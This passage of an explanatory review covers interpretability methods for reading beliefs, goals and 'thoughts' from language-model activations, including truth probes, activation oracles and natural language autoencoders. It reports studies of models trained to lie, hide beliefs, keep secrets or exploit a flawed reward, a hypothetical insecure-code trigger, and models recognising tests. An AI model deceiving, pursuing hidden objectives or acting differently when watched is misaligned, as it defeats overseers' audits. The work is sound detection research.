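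In the first tests, only the false answers came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, and most probes seemed to do well. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same instruction. They also built three harder tests. The true answer was the less likely one in the first, contradicted a character's private belief in the second, and broke an instruction in the third. For example, a model might be told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

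The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth unlikely | Truth contradicts character | Truth breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
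| Simple true and false statements, in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row shows a probe developed from Marks and Tegmark's. It performs fairly well on role-play, but its score of 0.11 in the last column suggests that it partly detects whether an answer follows instructions. In ordinary training data, answers that follow instructions are usually also true.

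The bottom row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data included cases in which the model had orders to answer falsely, so its success in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on role-play is more impressive. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find more confounding properties, and there may already be one in another model, Gemma 4. There, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on role-play with the same instruction.

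Even for the new probe, the tests could not show whether it detects truth or the model's default belief. The researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the default belief was always true, and a probe for either one would have had the same scores. Questions that the model consistently gets wrong could separate the two.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, gets closer to this problem by studying 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that they contradict in their answers. Cooney verified these beliefs using the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Probes that worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. A judge that read the chain of thought still reached 0.82 accuracy, but partly because the study had chosen beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident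 claims about what a model believes.

Researchers also have to show that a probe adds something beyond asking the model. Anthropic asked models that had learned to lie to judge whether their own statements were truthful, and this method scored 0.82 on average, on the same scale as the table. Such answers may be a useful check on a model's honesty, but they do not show which activations, if any, carry its beliefs.

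### Reading goals from activations

Even a perfect belief probe would not reveal what a model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them. A model can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some could do this reliably. A probe that checks whether each statement is true measures the wrong property in such cases.

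Philosophers have also proposed criteria for goals. Friedman and Duede discuss several for intentions. An intention should bring the world into line with its content, concern the future, allow for more than one way of succeeding, resist constant reconsideration and form part of a larger plan. One candidate for an intention in a language model is the *function vector*, an activation pattern that makes the model perform a task. For example, after a few pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model has a pattern that makes it give the opposite of the next word. Adding that pattern in another context can make the model give opposites there. The pattern is abstract, since it works for many words, but it might only switch the model into a mode of giving opposites, much as a firing pin sets off a cartridge without representing anything.

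A 2025 experiment by Anthropic's researchers comes closer to showing a goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. When they added features for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The features concerned a word the model had not yet written, and the words leading up to it changed to suit it.

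But its content could also be a prediction that the line will end with "rabbit". A goal and a prediction are hard to separate in a system that writes the text it is predicting. To test which it is, an experimenter could insert a few words that make "rabbit" an unlikely ending. A prediction should then weaken, but a model with the goal should steer the rest of the line back towards "rabbit".

Networks that learn to act by trial and error offer cleaner tests. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They used probes to decode where the network was going to push the boxes, and they made it follow a different route by changing its activations. This is good evidence that the network represents a plan. It is weaker evidence about the goal, because the aim of getting boxes onto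 target squares was the same in every puzzle and the experimenters already knew it.

In another 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever a flawed scoring system would reward, then had four teams try to discover this goal. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoder features were among the tools that helped. But those teams could also search the training data, so their success does not show that the goal could be read from activations alone.

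The evidence for goals is thinner partly because goals are harder to label. It is easy to collect thousands of statements whose truth is settled, but there is no similar collection of goals that language models are known to have. Researchers have to give a model a goal through instructions or training, and a probe may then detect the instruction rather than the goal. The model also constantly processes other people's goals. If a user asks for help with winning an election, a state with the content *the user wins the election* could be the model's goal, its record of what the user wants, or just the topic of the conversation.

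Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study both activations and behaviour across many situations. Their argument is especially persuasive for goals, which show up in how a system responds to obstacles. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and a particular direction becomes active just before it writes the code. The direction could carry the goal *the user's computer is vulnerable*, or it could trigger a learned habit. If the model can't write the insecure code and instead recommends switching off the firewall while the direction is active, a habit of writing insecure code would not explain the recommendation.

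## Translating activations into sentences

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. A truth probe, for example, will not reveal that a model is planning a rhyme. Chalmers wants something more open-ended, which he calls *thought logging*. A thought log would be a running list of an AI system's attitudes, inferred from facts about its computation and, where necessary, its surroundings.

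In his example, a chess system has the goal of winning the game. It judges, with credence 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then adopts that move as a further goal and makes it.

A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones, or only those that match a query. A more ambitious log would also include the system's reasons, such as a link from the judgement about f8 to the goal of moving there, and the mechanisms responsible.

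### Radical interpretation

The idea goes back to a philosophical problem about people. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what someone believes, wants and means from the person's behaviour alone. He called this *radical interpretation*. In his reply a year later, David Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs, desires and language of a man called Karl, starting only from the physical facts about him, including all the facts about his brain. Lewis proposed that the answers say that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses.

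Lewis did not think anyone could do this in practice, because nobody knows that much about a person's brain. Researchers know nearly that much about an artificial network, but they have no agreed rule for inferring attitudes from those facts, since theories of content conflict even in the case of the frog. Chalmers hopes that theories limited to certain systems or attitudes will be enough.

A model's written chain of thought often gives false reasons for the model's answers and leaves out much of what influenced them. Researchers have therefore tried to translate the activations themselves into sentences.

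### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The simplest method needs no training. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher records an activation pattern while a model reads some text. A second copy of the model reads a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and the researcher replaces one of the copy's activation patterns with the recorded one. If the first text was about the Eiffel Tower, the copy might answer "Paris", although its prompt never mentioned the tower. This can work because the copy's layers already process patterns of the same kind.

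LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains the copy to answer questions about activations. The training data include conversations in which the assistant is told to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The copy receives activations from the conversation and a question about the assistant's tone. The researchers know the correct answer because they know the instructions.

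Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples of three kinds. The first were questions about instructions, as in LatentQA. The second were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that produced the activations. This third task needs no labels, so researchers can use any text.

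To insert a recorded pattern v at a position where the oracle's own pattern is h, they rescale v to the length of h and add it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Rescaling a recorded pattern of (0, 2) to the same length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). A recorded pattern of (0, 20) would give the same sum, so the oracle cannot use the overall strength of the recorded activity.

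The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. In another test, models followed instructions they had received in code and would not reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that did not use activations did better than the oracle.

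Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not indicate uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the problems to the LatentQA conversations and the token-prediction task. Its proposed remedies include better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and training on text that the target model wrote.

### Describing an activation without a question

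A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, a decoder may say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a decoder to write descriptions without being asked anything specific. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a piece of English text in place of a list of features:

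1. Researchers record an activation pattern h from one layer of the target model.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a pattern ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

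FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation pattern. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable English. A verbalizer and a reconstructor could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the score improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor does not seem to depend on a code hidden in the exact wording.

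The descriptions still contain many false details, and further training did not reduce the proportion of details that were false. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

### Whose knowledge is it?

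Even when a decoder's description is correct, the facts in it may not come from the activation. The decoder might recover the original text from the activation and then answer from its own general knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. They compared the decoders with an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

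| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. The researchers inserted the activation at every layer and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the resulting outputs contained the right answer.

They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the result to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 0.64. These questions therefore cannot show that the LatentQA decoder does more than recover the text, though the result does not prove that it works that way. When Li and colleagues gave the decoder knowledge that the target model lacked, the decoder tended to describe its own knowledge instead of the target's.

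A better test uses facts that only the target model was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, with details such as a favourite food and board game. The researchers then gave the models only "My name is" and a name, and an oracle that had not been trained on the biographies used the models' activations to answer questions about that person. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Many answers were true of only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would often have a 3–5% chance of being right. An untrained decoder was right about 5% of the time. The oracle therefore got some information from the activations that was in neither the text nor its own training, though not much from the open models.

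The evidence from auditing is harder to interpret. Automated investigators using a natural language autoencoder could discover the hidden objective of the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit a flawed scoring system, without searching the model's training data. But the autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. Although this doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, it makes it harder to tell whether the knowledge was present in the particular activation the verbalizer described.

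*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another useful comparison, which uses English essays by writers with one of nine native languages. A model has to identify the writer's native language from either the essay or descriptions of the model's activations while reading it, and the request is worded in 32 different ways. If the model did better with the descriptions, they would reveal information that it does not report when asked about the essay directly.

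### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

A description can also come from the right activation and still be wrong about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider a description that lists the apologetic words that activate a state, such as "unfortunately", and then explains the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right pattern. If so, replacing the explanation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score.

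Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. Deleting a false claim also worsened the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text, which suggests that the reconstructor is sensitive to relevance as well as truth.

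Testing a claim about what a state does requires intervening on that state. In one experiment, researchers returned to the "grab it" rhyme, using Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activation patterns, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

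A second experiment is more informative because the edited description did not contain the new answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steering the model in the same way made it give odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might instead represent what the instructions say, or be a disposition towards even numbers, and that the same change could affect any of these. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt.

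Šekrst and Geld suggest testing descriptions clause by clause. If editing a clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score does not support that clause. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes in the way the clause implies.

### A decoder that always answers in sentences

These decoders write English because researchers trained them to, so their output is not evidence that an activation pattern has the structure of a sentence or that its content is a proposition. Given only the Golden Gate Bridge direction, a decoder might write "The text is about the Golden Gate Bridge", which expresses a proposition, even though the direction may represent only the bridge.

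A decoder's wording is weak evidence of what neural activity represents, because it depends on the captions used in training. Suppose someone trains a language model to describe the activity of the frog's fly-detecting neuron, using human-written captions for each recording. The decoder will write "There is a fly" if the captions mention flies and "There is food" if they mention food. In a pond where nearly every small, dark, moving thing is an edible fly, both versions will be right equally often, and neither will help settle whether Millikan or Neander is correct. A decoder for Fogassi's parietal mirror neurons could likewise write "He wants to eat it" or "The hand will go to the mouth", depending on who wrote the captions.

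Attitudes can come from the captions too. The verbalizer first learned its style from summaries written in response to a prompt about what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

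A decoder's sentences can be true even if the decoder supplies their grammar. "The chest is north of the table" can accurately describe what a map represents, although the map contains no words. Researchers can also test how an activation state is structured without relying on the decoder's grammar. Suppose a model has read that a dog bit a man. A researcher edits the description so that the man bites the dog, and steers the model with the difference between the activations for the two versions. If the model now recommends a vet instead of a doctor, and the method works for many new pairs, the change in advice is evidence that activations can carry information about who did what to whom.

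### Two logs for one chess player

There may also be more than one correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference on philosophy and psychology, raises this problem for interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation of it says they are. Following Quine and Davidson, it argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes might make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. A log would then have no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and its entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

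Extending the chess example shows how this might happen. Suppose the move to f8 wins if the opponent misses a clever reply and loses if the opponent sees it, while a safer move draws either way. The system chooses the move with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the opponent misses the reply | 0.8 | 0.4 |
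| Value of a win, draw or loss if the opponent misses it | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Value of a win, draw or loss if the opponent sees it | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1/3, 1/6, 0 |
| Expected value of moving to f8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected value of the safer move | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Log B halves one credence, from 0.8 to 0.4, and doubles the values that go with it. It triples the other credence, from 0.2 to 0.6, and divides its values by three. The products of credence and value stay the same, so both logs imply the same choice between any moves whose results depend on whether the opponent sees the reply. But only one of them implies that the system expects the opponent to miss it.

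Log B is strange because it makes a win worth six times as much against an opponent who misses the reply. A rule that the same result must always have the same value would exclude it. This is close to the abstract's conclusion that we must either find strict constraints of this kind or give up interpretivism. A theory like Dretske's avoids this form of the problem because it does not leave content to the best overall interpretation. Internal evidence might also help. A state that rises and falls with evidence about the opponent's skill and stands at 0.8 would support log A, but only if we are entitled to read its value as a credence, which again requires a theory of content.

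### Why behaviour matters

Friedman and Duede think researchers who look for attitudes inside a model often begin at the wrong level. Their argument comes from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We need to know that birds fly, and how flapping their wings lets them fly, before we can ask what feathers contribute.

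Their more detailed example is a weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Researchers had mapped its responses using signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched fish catching prey, they realised that these signals resembled communication from other fish, while prey affected only a small part of the field. They then tested signals that covered a small area and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

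Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, its available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. Only such variation could separate attitudes that look the same in a single recording, such as belief and acceptance. The planned rhyme raises a similar problem. Some evidence suggests that a rhyme the model has not chosen can still affect how it writes the line. This need not mean that the model has no firm intention, because people also keep a second plan open while they carry out the first.

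They accept that work on internal mechanisms can produce important results, but think many questions about trust and control can be answered without deciding whether a model has beliefs. Their view is less convincing when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. If the model treats every variation an experimenter tries as a test, its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

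Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for this kind of recognition. In seven of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts had at least one description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, although the model never wrote that it was. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions had such a description, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally made such descriptions less common. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing *this prompt looks artificial* would change in the same way as one representing *I am being tested*.

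### How to test a log

An imperfect log could still be useful. Chalmers accepts that describing a model's algorithm may predict its behaviour better than attributing attitudes to it, but thinks attitudes can provide reasons and generalisations that people can follow. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations from well before the reply suggested it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The descriptions were useful here whether or not the model literally believed anything about the user.

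To find out whether a log adds anything to behavioural evidence, researchers could ask three groups of forecasters to predict what a model will do in new situations. All three would receive the text the model is reading and a record of its past behaviour. The second group would also receive a log that a decoder produced from the activations, and the third would receive a log that the same decoder produced from the text alone. If the second group did no better than the first, the log would add nothing useful. If it did better than the first but no better than the third, the improvement would come from what the decoder can predict from the text, not from the activations. The situations should include some in which past behaviour is misleading, for example because the model has only ever acted under supervision.

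Individual entries need more specific tests. To distinguish *I am being tested* from *this prompt looks artificial*, an experimenter could give the model an exam-style question with convincing evidence that a real user needs the answer, and a casual message with equally convincing evidence that it is a test. The first entry is better supported if the state varies with the evidence instead of the format, and if changing the state makes the model act as though it were, or were not, being watched. No such experiment could distinguish between two logs that predict the same results in every possible case, as logs A and B do for the chess player's moves, although either log would be enough for someone who only wants to predict the next move.
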